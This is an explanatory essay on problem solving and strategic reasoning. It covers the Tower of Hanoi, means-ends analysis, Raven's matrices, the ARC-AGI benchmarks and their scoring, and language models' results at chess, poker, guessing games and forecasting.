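1. Small disk from A to C
2. Medium disk from A to B
3. Small disk from C to B
4. Large disk from A to C
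5. Small disk from B to A
6. Medium disk from B to C
7. Small disk from A to C

No shorter solution exists. The large disk can't move to C until the other two are on B, which takes at least three moves. Moving the large disk takes one more, and bringing the other two to C takes another three. The same argument works for any number of disks. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then:

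T(n) = 2 × T(n − 1) + 1

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so one disk takes 1 move, four take 15 and ten take 1,023.

The number of states grows even faster. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, and the rules fix the order of the disks on each peg, so n disks have 3ⁿ states, which is 27 for three disks and 59,049 for ten. A computer can search all of them in a moment, but a person can't keep them in mind and needs a better method.

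### The General Problem Solver

In the late 1950s Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, which used a method that people also seem to use. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks out the most important difference and looks for a move that would remove it. If the rules don't allow that move yet, making it possible becomes a subgoal, which the program works towards in the same way. Newell and Simon called this *means-ends analysis*.

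At the start of the three-disk puzzle, the most important difference is that the large disk is on A instead of C. Moving it would remove the difference, but two disks are on top of it, so the program sets the subgoal of getting both of them to B. The medium disk can't move either, because the small one is on top of it, so the next subgoal is to move the small disk to C. The rules allow this, and it is the first of the seven moves.

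"General" referred to the program's method, which could work on both logic exercises and the Tower of Hanoi. But a person first had to describe each problem in a standard form, with its states, its moves, the differences that mattered and the moves that might remove them. Writing this description can be the hardest part of solving a problem.

Means-ends analysis also works poorly when reaching the goal requires temporarily moving away from it. In river-crossing puzzles, for example, somebody has to bring the boat back, which reduces the number of people on the far bank.

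### Puzzles and other problems

A problem is *well-defined* if the solver knows the start, the permitted moves and how to recognise the goal. A sudoku is well-defined, because anyone can check whether a completed grid obeys the rules. A problem is *ill-defined* if the solver lacks any of these. Planning a friend's farewell party is ill-defined, because the planner has to decide what would make the party good, and may change their mind after learning that the friend hates speeches.

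Problems also differ in how much the solver needs to know beforehand.

| | Little special knowledge | Expert knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined | Sudoku, Tower of Hanoi | Proving a conjecture about polytopes |
| Ill-defined | Planning a farewell party | Designing a hospital |

Puzzles in the ordinary sense belong in the top left of the table. Their instructions contain nearly everything the solver needs, so a beginner can start at once. Expert problems depend on knowledge the solver must already have. For example, an experienced mechanic who hears a rattle may know the cause immediately, while a beginner who reasons equally well can only guess.

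### Matrices and fluid reasoning

Psychologists use puzzles to test fluid reasoning, which means finding patterns and applying them to new problems that learned methods can't solve. A good puzzle depends much less on schooling than a vocabulary question, which mostly tests what a person has already learned. Puzzles of this kind are therefore a fairer way to compare people with different educations.

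The best-known puzzles of this kind are Raven's Progressive Matrices, which the psychologist John Raven published in the 1930s. Each item is a pattern with one piece missing, and the person taking the test picks the missing piece from several options. Here is an item in the same style, described in words:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, 1 dot | Square, 2 dots | Triangle, 3 dots |
| Square, 1 dot | Triangle, 2 dots | Circle, 3 dots |
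| Triangle, 1 dot | Circle, 2 dots | ? |

Each row contains one circle, one square and one triangle, so the missing shape is a square. The number of dots increases by one from left to right, so the square has three dots. Someone who noticed only the shapes might choose a square with two dots. Items with more rules are harder because the solver has to discover each rule and keep track of all of them.

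A matrix puzzle tests fluid reasoning only if it is new to the person. After fifty similar items, most people have a routine, such as checking the shapes first and then counting the dots, so they no longer have to work out how to approach the problem.

### Longer puzzles and sudden failure

The most widely discussed study testing language models on puzzles is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It uses four puzzles, chosen because their difficulty can be raised without changing the rules.

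| Puzzle | Task | How it grows |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg | n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker jumping | Swap red and blue checkers in a line with one gap, never moving backwards | n of each colour take (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River crossing | Take actors and their agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | More pairs of actors and agents |
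| Blocks world | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | More blocks |

The researchers gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. Most of the models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before answering. For Claude and DeepSeek, the researchers also tested versions that answer without one.

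The ordinary versions matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. On large puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but models began to fail at around eight disks, which take 255.

Two other results surprised the researchers. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, it wrote less reasoning, although it had plenty of room for more. Giving a model the solution method, so that it only had to carry out the steps, hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

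#### Replies to the study

Alex Lawsen wrote the comment *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) largely with the model Claude Opus. It blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. The clearest error was in the river-crossing puzzle, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. The study marked models as failing when they did not solve these impossible versions.

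The error doesn't explain all the failures on that puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few examples of larger river crossings on the web, where the Tower of Hanoi is much more common. If they are right, the model was relying on familiarity, as some models did on the altered arithmetic problems of 2023 and 2024.

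Lawsen also argued that models stopped early because the lists of moves were too long. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But by his own figures, length limits can't explain the main result. He estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so eight disks would need about 2,550 of the 64,000 tokens allowed. He accepted this and suggested that the models misjudged how much they could write.

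Another explanation is that small errors add up over many moves. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. It will complete all 31 moves for five disks in about 73% of attempts, all 255 moves for eight disks in about 8%, and all 1,023 moves for ten disks in fewer than one attempt in ten thousand. Its accuracy would seem to collapse even though its skill at choosing a move had not changed. Small errors can't be the whole explanation, because they don't account for the shorter reasoning or for the failure on an 11-move river crossing.

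In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked models to write a program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they usually got it right. This suggests that the models knew the method. It is weaker evidence that they could have worked it out themselves, because the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses.

Later models can often avoid the long lists of moves by writing and running code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a 2026 test in which GPT-6 Astra faced a maze with guards. The model wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. Nobody had told it the rules of the game, so it also had to work out most of the problem description that people used to write for the General Problem Solver.

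### Grids with a hidden rule

The maze comes from the ARC-AGI tests, which are now the leading puzzle benchmarks for AI. Chollet introduced the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. Each item in the first two versions gives a few examples of a grid before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid of up to 30 by 30 cells.

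In this small item in the same style, each number stands for a colour and 0 means an empty cell:

| | Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 4 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 |
| Middle row | 0 0 3 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 5 0 0 |
| Bottom row | 0 0 0 | 2 0 3 | 1 0 0 | 1 4 0 | 0 7 0 |

Both examples fit the rule "move every coloured cell to the bottom row". But in the test grid, 6 and 7 are in the same column, so they can't both go in the bottom cell. Someone who thinks of the cells as solid objects falling under gravity will place the 6 on top of the 7. The answer is 0 0 0 in the top row, 0 6 0 in the middle and 5 7 0 at the bottom. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

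Solving the item requires no language or schooling, but it does require understanding that solid things can't pass through each other. Chollet limits the tests to such *core knowledge*, which people acquire very early in life. This knowledge includes the ideas of objects, simple geometry and basic physics.

The second version, from March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules or steps in one item. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for an average item in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second.

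### Games without instructions

The third version, from March 2026, has 135 short games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and then sees what changes. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to discover both. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, the player knows the start, the moves and the goal.

Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. One contest system guesses the rules and tests its guesses a few moves at a time. According to Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, the system keeps files of confirmed rules and of guesses it has ruled out.

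The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. The human figure for a level is roughly the median among those who finished it. *VISTA* (2026) gives the rule that the official scoring program uses for each level:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)², up to a maximum of 115%

An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with level 1 weighted 1, level 2 weighted 2 and so on. For example, an AI system might play a five-level game like this:

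| Level and weight | Human moves | AI moves | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 27 | 18 | 115% (the formula gives 225%) |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% |
| 5 | 60 | Did not finish | 0% |

The weighted total is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1.15 + 4 × 0.64 = 7.51. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 15, gives a score of about 50%. Another rule prevents very quick play on some levels from making up for levels the player never finished. It would limit the score here to 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, so it doesn't change the result.

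Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes exploration, since a player who takes twice as many moves as people gets only a quarter of the credit. However, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only moves in the game count, so a system can use any amount of computation between them without lowering its score.

### How quickly the scores rose

The scores below come mostly from ARC Prize. The May 2025 figure is from Chollet and colleagues' paper introducing the second version.

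| Version | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| 1 | December 2024 | Early version of o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing |
| 2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| 2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| 2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
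| 3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports an early result from an o3 model that had trained on the public examples. A few months later, models from the same family still solved almost none of the puzzles in the second version of ARC-AGI. A model scored close to the maximum on the third version about six months after its release.

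Newer figures came with the results of ARC Prize's annual contest on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score on the standard setup for the third version, at 81.2%. In the contest itself, where entries have to run on limited hardware without the internet, the winning score on the second version rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25%.

#### What the adapted setup preserves

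In the standard setup, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record of the game grows too long, the model continues from a condensed version, a process called *compaction*. Neither feature gives the model hints about the game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, in the official setup of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move and lost the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. This was like taking over someone else's half-finished crossword with a few notes in the margin, rather than continuing your own. With the two settings enabled, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

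The 99.9% is therefore GPT-6 Astra's score with its memory intact, and the 62.7% is its score when it had to rely on its notes. This doesn't settle whether such scores measure the model or the software around it, but the model did learn the games in both cases.

#### Comparison with people

With its reasoning preserved and its effort at the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Once the best models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

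The 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in that set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The average person scores much lower. OpenAI, which had an interest in the comparison, estimated from the official records that the average tester scored 48%.

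### Whether models find the intended rule

A solver can produce the right grid by following the wrong rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in the models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier grid puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "above and below" or "same and different". Each model had to give the finished grid and state the rule in words. The researchers judged whether each rule was intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong.

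In one puzzle, the grid is a single row and the answer is the colour in the middle. A person gave almost exactly that rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, put them in numerical order and return the second smallest. On a row of colours numbered 1, 5 and 9, both rules give 5, but on 5, 1, 9, the person's rule gives 1 and Claude's still gives 5. The numbers are only labels for colours, so their numerical order shouldn't matter.

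When given the grids as numbers, o3 got up to 77% of the answers right, compared with 73% for people. But the best models stated the intended rule considerably less often than people did, so accuracy alone made the models look better at this kind of abstraction than they were.

When the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of numbers, the models did much worse, and o3 without tools got only 5.6% of the grids right. Yet a substantial share of the rules the models stated were the intended ones. They often found the rule but couldn't produce the grid, so these scores understated their ability.

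The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the people saw colours and the high-scoring models saw numbers. Numerical order is an obvious thing to try when reading a row of digits. Testing people on the digits as well would show how much of the difference comes from the format. The models may also have stated rules they hadn't used, though the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues examined.

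These results are for models from 2025. The best models now score 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI. Repeating the check on them would require puzzles where the intended rule and the likely shortcuts give different answers.

### Whether solving unfamiliar puzzles shows general intelligence

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared that the AGI era had begun, based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize, which designed the test, calls the result a major milestone but disagrees with that declaration. When it launched the third version, it said that top scores would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when GPT-6 Astra reached them.

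There is still a serious case for treating the score as evidence of general intelligence. If intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, as Chollet defines it, a system that learns new games in fewer moves than people has shown some intelligence. How much depends on how new the games were to the system and how much they resemble other things people learn to do.

The puzzles in the first two versions were probably less new to recent models than they seemed. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. It also explains how a developer could avoid the need for fluid reasoning by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. The model would then have practised puzzles very close to each test item, even though the item itself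 was new.

ARC Prize made the private games of the third version quite different from the public ones to prevent this. The precaution is necessary because a program that only replays recorded human moves gets 100% on the public games. But developers could still train models on their own games in the same general style, and no one could tell from a score whether they had. People who have played many video games have a similar advantage with a new one, but we would still say they are learning it.

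Very limited systems can also do well on the grids. In 2025 ARC Prize gave an award for a network that solved about 45% of the first version with only about 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Large language models have many thousands of times as many. A network this small can't hold a conversation or plan a journey, so solving nearly half of the puzzles doesn't require general intelligence. It solved only about 8% of the second version, which suggests that narrow systems are less able to solve harder puzzles.

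Skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle doesn't guarantee skill at another, either. ARC Prize's *Results* lists an October 2026 version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1% on the second version's grids and 5.8% on the third version's games. The setup may account for some of that difference, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, someone who saw only the grid score would probably have expected the model to do better at the games.

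The most important limit is that all these puzzles are well-defined from the designer's point of view. The player of a game in the third version doesn't know the goal at first, but each game has one and ends when the player reaches it. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect. By contrast, a head teacher trying to improve a struggling school has to decide what improvement means, may wait years for the results and can't simply undo a decision. ARC Prize gives much the same reason for its own caution, saying that its games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

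Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, found the results impressive, but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the key question is how robust the new ability is. He expects many problems to appear on open-ended tasks of this kind. His expectation is reasonable, though similar ones have not lasted long. In spring 2026 the *ARC-AGI-3* paper described machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce major innovations as "still well outside our reach". By December, according to Faisal, ARC Prize's organisers were comparing the abilities its games require with those behind new mathematical proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis.

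Those proofs make the puzzle scores more convincing, because they show that leading AI systems can also solve hard problems of a very different kind. But proving a theorem is also a well-defined problem, so the proofs add little evidence about ill-defined ones. The organisers plan to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than only known ones.

Puzzle solving at this level can't be a requirement for general intelligence either. If OpenAI's estimate is about right, the average tester scores below 50% on the games, and in some games most of the people who tried failed. Those people can still hold down jobs, raise children and learn to drive, and a machine that matched them in everything would also fail many of the puzzles.

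## Strategy and judgement under uncertainty

In a card game or a salary negotiation, unlike in a puzzle, the result of a person's choice also depends on what other people choose, and they may be trying to predict what that person will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, defines a *strategy* as a rule that specifies what a player will do in every situation they could face, including those that may never happen. An example for an auction is "Open at £100, then bid £10 more whenever someone outbids me, but never go above £250."

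*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes strategic reasoning from other reasoning by the need to anticipate what others will do and how that should affect one's own decision. The everyday use of "strategy" is looser and includes a student's decision to answer the easy exam questions first, even though nobody is working against her. Planning is also distinct from strategy. Burnell and colleagues define it as formulating sequences of future actions to achieve a goal, and one sequence is often enough. A plan for a camping trip, for example, doesn't need to allow for an opponent's response.

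Researchers haven't settled whether strategy is one ability. The taxonomy from Burnell and colleagues puts planning under executive functions, and puts negotiation and *theory of mind* under social cognition. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend. If that division is right, a low score on a test of strategy could mean that a system plans badly or that it misjudges people. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) treats reasoning about an opponent's intentions and predictions as a skill that models need separate training for, because their usual way of reasoning doesn't account for other players.

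### Safe strategies and profitable ones

Some good strategies involve chance. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who always plays rock will soon start losing to opponents who play paper. A player who picks randomly, with an equal chance of each option, breaks even on average against any opponent. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and game theorists call such a combination a *Nash equilibrium*.

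Equilibrium play is safe, but it doesn't take advantage of a weak opponent. Suppose the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who always plays paper will win half the rounds and lose a quarter, while the equilibrium strategy will only break even. But an opponent who notices the pattern can switch to scissors.

### Guessing what other people will guess

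In one well-known game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the player closest to two thirds of the average. The best guess depends on how far the other players think ahead.

| Steps of reasoning | What the player expects | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in particular | 50, on average |
| 1 | Others will average 50 | 33 |
| 2 | Others will guess 33 | 22 |
| 3 | Others will guess 22 | 15 |
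| 4 | Others will guess 15 | 10 |

After k steps the guess is 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows. The equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, because the target is then 0 and any higher guess would be further from it.

Against real people, 0 often loses. If five players guess 50, 33, 33, 22 and 0, the average is 27.6 and the target, two-thirds of that, is 18.4, so the player who guessed 22 wins. The player who guessed 0 reasoned further than anyone else but overestimated how far the others would reason. To win, a player needs to reason about one step further than the others. *K-Level Reasoning* (2024) tested language models on a version where the target is 80% of the average. It compares the game to investing, where people have to predict how others will value a share as well as what it is worth.

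A guess therefore reflects both how far a player can reason and how far they think others will. A mathematician playing against a class of eight-year-olds might sensibly choose 33. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) separates the two by also having people play a two-player version, in which the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 20 and 60, for example, the target is 26.7, so 20 wins. A player who chooses 0 can't lose, so they don't need to predict the other's guess.

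Even this version is difficult for people. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) compares language models with 132 first-year students and 130 professionals who knew game theory well. In the original experiment, a large majority of these people did not choose 0.

People also change their guesses when they play against machines. In the larger game, they chose 0 in 4.2% of cases against other people and 15.3% against language models, apparently because they expected the models to reason further.

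Early language models did not always deserve that confidence. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) estimated how many steps of reasoning lay behind six models' choices in this game and two similar ones. Most models reasoned less deeply than people typically do, but OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did better than people and the other models. Because the guessing game is famous, a model's training data may have included the answer, 0. The researchers who used the two-player version disguised their description of it for this reason.

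*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes a better test, in which the model faces an opponent whose depth of reasoning is fixed at between 0 and 9 steps. The correct choice is always one step deeper. In one condition the model reads a description of how the opponent reasons, and in the other it sees only some of the opponent's past choices and has to infer the depth. A wrong choice can't be explained by the model expecting a different kind of opponent, as it could in the ordinary guessing game.

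### Elo ratings

Most game tests compare players by their results against each other. Researchers often convert these results into *Elo ratings*, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then:

expected score of A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

If A is rated 200 points higher, the exponent is −0.5. Since 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, A's expected score is 1 ÷ 1.32, or about 0.76. Over 100 games, A might win 60, draw 32 and lose 8.

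After each game, the players' ratings change according to how surprising the result was:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K is a constant that sets how much ratings change after each game. If K is 20, the stronger player gains about 5 points for winning and loses about 15 for losing.

Only differences between ratings matter. Adding 500 to everyone's rating would leave every prediction the same, so a rating means little unless the reader knows who else is in the group. OpenAI's model o3 has at least four published chess ratings. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives it an estimated human rating of 1686, and *LLM CHESS* (2025) gives it about 758 at low reasoning effort. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which fixes the lowest-rated model at 0, gives it 1009, and the leaderboard chessbenchllm, which uses the chess site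 Lichess's scale, gives it 1334. Part of this spread comes from differences in instructions and effort settings, but a reader would learn almost nothing by comparing one model's 1009 with another's 1334 from a different list.

### Programs built for one game

AI systems beat the best human players at several games long before language models could play them. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match, largely by examining around 200 million positions a second. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), played millions of games against itself and became stronger than any human player in all three games. Libratus and Pluribus also surpassed the best human players in forms of poker.

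Diplomacy is a harder case because its seven players negotiate in private before moving simultaneously, and their promises aren't binding. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, scored more than twice the human average across 40 online games, but it was not clearly better than the best human players. Leon Guertler, who co-founded a site that tests language models on games, said in IBM Research's *Can LLMs learn social skills by playing games?* that AI has never been superhuman at negotiation and that "we don't even know what that would look like."

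None of these programs could do much outside its own game. AlphaZero used the same learning method for all three of its games but needed a separately trained network for each. Researchers studying general strategic ability have therefore turned to language models, which were not built to play games.

### Language models at chess

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, opened Game Arena in August 2025. In its chess contest, each model reads a text description of the position and the moves so far, then writes its next move. It doesn't get a list of legal moves, and it loses if it gives four illegal answers in a row. Each pair of models plays 40 games.

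Among the models of early 2026, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the highest Elo rating, 1325, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 1297, o3 at 1009 and GPT-5.2 at 933. Claude Opus 4.5 was rated only 236. At these ratings, Gemini 3 Pro should score about 0.86 per game against o3.

Models may have memorised the first moves of a chess game, since these are widely available online. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) notes that models in the original contest tended to use a few familiar openings, especially the Sicilian Defence. Game Arena added a version that starts from one of 20 popular openings, so that models can't always play their favourite. Recall isn't enough for a whole game, because most games soon reach a position that nobody has recorded. An analysis with the chess program Stockfish found that the models were about level early on but far apart by the middle of the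 game, as one would expect if all of them knew the openings but only some could play on from there.

Models have improved quickly. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in over 800 games, and none could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur. Some lost to a player making random moves. In November 2026, the chessbenchllm leaderboard rated Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, roughly the level of a strong club player, and GPT-6 Astra at 1996. Maia-1100's rating on the same scale is 1628. The leaderboard fixes the ratings of a few programs that have played thousands of games against people on Lichess, so its ratings can be compared with human ones. But Gemini 4 Carbon had played only 13 games, so its true rating could plausibly be anywhere from about 2040 to 2450.

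On the same list, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model that answers without reasoning first, has a rating of 1643 after 118 games. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, has a rating of 501 at its highest effort setting after 55 games, so the older model should beat it almost every time. Yet GPT-5.5 is far better at mathematics and programming. The older model was probably trained on a great many written records of chess games and became good at continuing them, which is a real skill at chess but weak evidence of strategic ability in general.

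A system's strength can also come from one of its parts. Princeton researchers released a chess-playing language model called Queen in October 2026. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports that Queen is rated 2697, which is grandmaster level, but contains a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero that is rated 2987 on its own. The language model had learned to put that network's judgement into words, and without the network it was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

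### Poker and newly invented games

Unlike chess players, who see the whole board, poker players have to act without knowing their opponents' cards. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had each language model play 5,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to an equilibrium. It adjusted the results for luck and reported them in big blinds, the larger of the two bets players must make before seeing their cards.

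| Player | Big blinds lost per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest effort | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8 |
| A program that folds whenever it can | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 |
| GPT-4 | 136.2 |
| A program that acts at random | 284.9 |

GPT-4, the best model of 2023, lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. GPT-5.3's loss is still large, since strong professionals typically win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands from their opponents. But Slumbot, which won the last computer poker championship in 2018, lost to GTO Wizard AI by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. Against this one opponent, GPT-5.3, a general-purpose language model, does about as well as Slumbot, a specialised poker program.

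GPT-5.3 might do much worse against opponents other than GTO Wizard AI. Provost and colleagues found that it played too predictably. In one common situation, it re-raised only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know to fold. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it never takes advantage of this. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who always picks rock breaks even against someone who chooses at random. GPT-5.3 also misread about 2% of its own hands, for instance by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit.

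Game Arena's poker contest gives models a chance to learn about each other. They play in blocks of 100 hands, have access to all earlier hands in the block, and see the opponent's cards after every hand. To reduce the effect of luck, each block is dealt twice, with the players swapping cards the second time. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues still considered 20,000 hands per pair of models necessary, because a weak player can easily win a short match.

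Poker has the same problem as chess openings, since so much has been written about how to play it. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using a program to generate new card games. In one of them, the players hold three cards each from a deck of eight, may risk a chip to look at an opponent's card, and lose three points for every king. Twelve models played over 40,000 matches of 50 such games. GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips per game above the average model, though its lead over the next three was too small to be certain. Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model, was 2.56 chips below average.

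Perfect play could be calculated for 27 games. The leading models did as well against it as an equilibrium player would, while weaker ones lost. The ranking of the models also predicted results in six quite different games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, more accurately than a ranking by general capability did. This is the best evidence so far that language models have some strategic skill that carries over from one game to another.

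Predicting opponents seems to contribute little to that skill at present. Models gained about 0.7 chips per game when the researchers told them the opponent's strategy, so they could use that information. But reasoning about an unknown opponent during a single deal did not improve their results.

### From winning games to general strategic ability

Many researchers hope that games will reveal a broader ability. Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind writes in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) that mastering diverse games demonstrates proficiency "across distinct cognitive skills". Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say that the abilities poker requires apply directly to financial strategy, supply chains and disaster response. The reasoning is that games, business and politics all demand foresight and a sense of what others will do, so a system that masters games should be well equipped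 for business and politics too.

The argument assumes that a machine wins games by using the abilities people would need. Deep Blue is the classic counterexample, and Queen is a recent one. A defender can reply that a system should be tested on more than one game, including new ones, because it is unlikely to have a separate trick for each. *GENSTRAT*'s results support this reply, but all its games came from the same software, and a negotiation game with a fixed set of legal moves is very different from a meeting between a union and an employer.

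A deeper difficulty is that, in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can become superhuman without understanding anyone, as GTO Wizard AI does, because an equilibrium strategy avoids losing on average whoever the opponent is. In most situations outside games, no strategy gives this guarantee. Suppose two flatmates are dividing the chores, and one hates cooking while the other hates cleaning. Both can benefit, but only if each finds out what the other wants. Someone who treated the conversation as poker would hide their preferences and probably end up with a worse deal.

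Games with several players and open conversation are better tests of this. Game Arena's other contest is Werewolf, in which two of eight players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to identify them through discussion and votes. Players have to judge who is lying, and the werewolves have to lie well. According to Kelly, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led in January 2026 and could spot players whose votes contradicted their public claims. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a similar contest, which also tests how well models cooperate. In both contests, however, all the players are AI systems, so a model that judges other models well might still misjudge people, who lie for different reasons and reveal it in different ways.

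A single rating can also hide what a system is good at. *Poker Arena* (2026) scored seven models on nine aspects of poker, such as how well they chose the size of their bets, and four of the models came first on at least one aspect. Two players with equal winnings may have different strengths, which would matter to a company choosing a negotiating assistant.

### Judging how likely something is

A poker player deciding whether to call a bet is also making a judgement under uncertainty, the other ability in this part of the list. If calling costs 50 chips and could win 150, the call breaks even when the player wins a quarter of the time. With a 30% chance of winning, it gains 10 chips on average, although it will usually lose. If the player believes the chance is 30% but it is really 15%, the same call loses 20 chips on average. A sound strategy can therefore fail because the estimate behind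 it is wrong.

One way estimates can be good is by being *calibrated*, meaning that things a person calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Burnell and colleagues list this ability under metacognition, describing it as estimating how likely an action is to succeed or an answer is to be correct. A single case cannot show whether someone is calibrated, because a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a day that stays dry has not necessarily made a mistake.

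Researchers usually score forecasts with the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each forecast, they take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better.

| Forecast | Probability given | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain tomorrow | 0.8 | It rained | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
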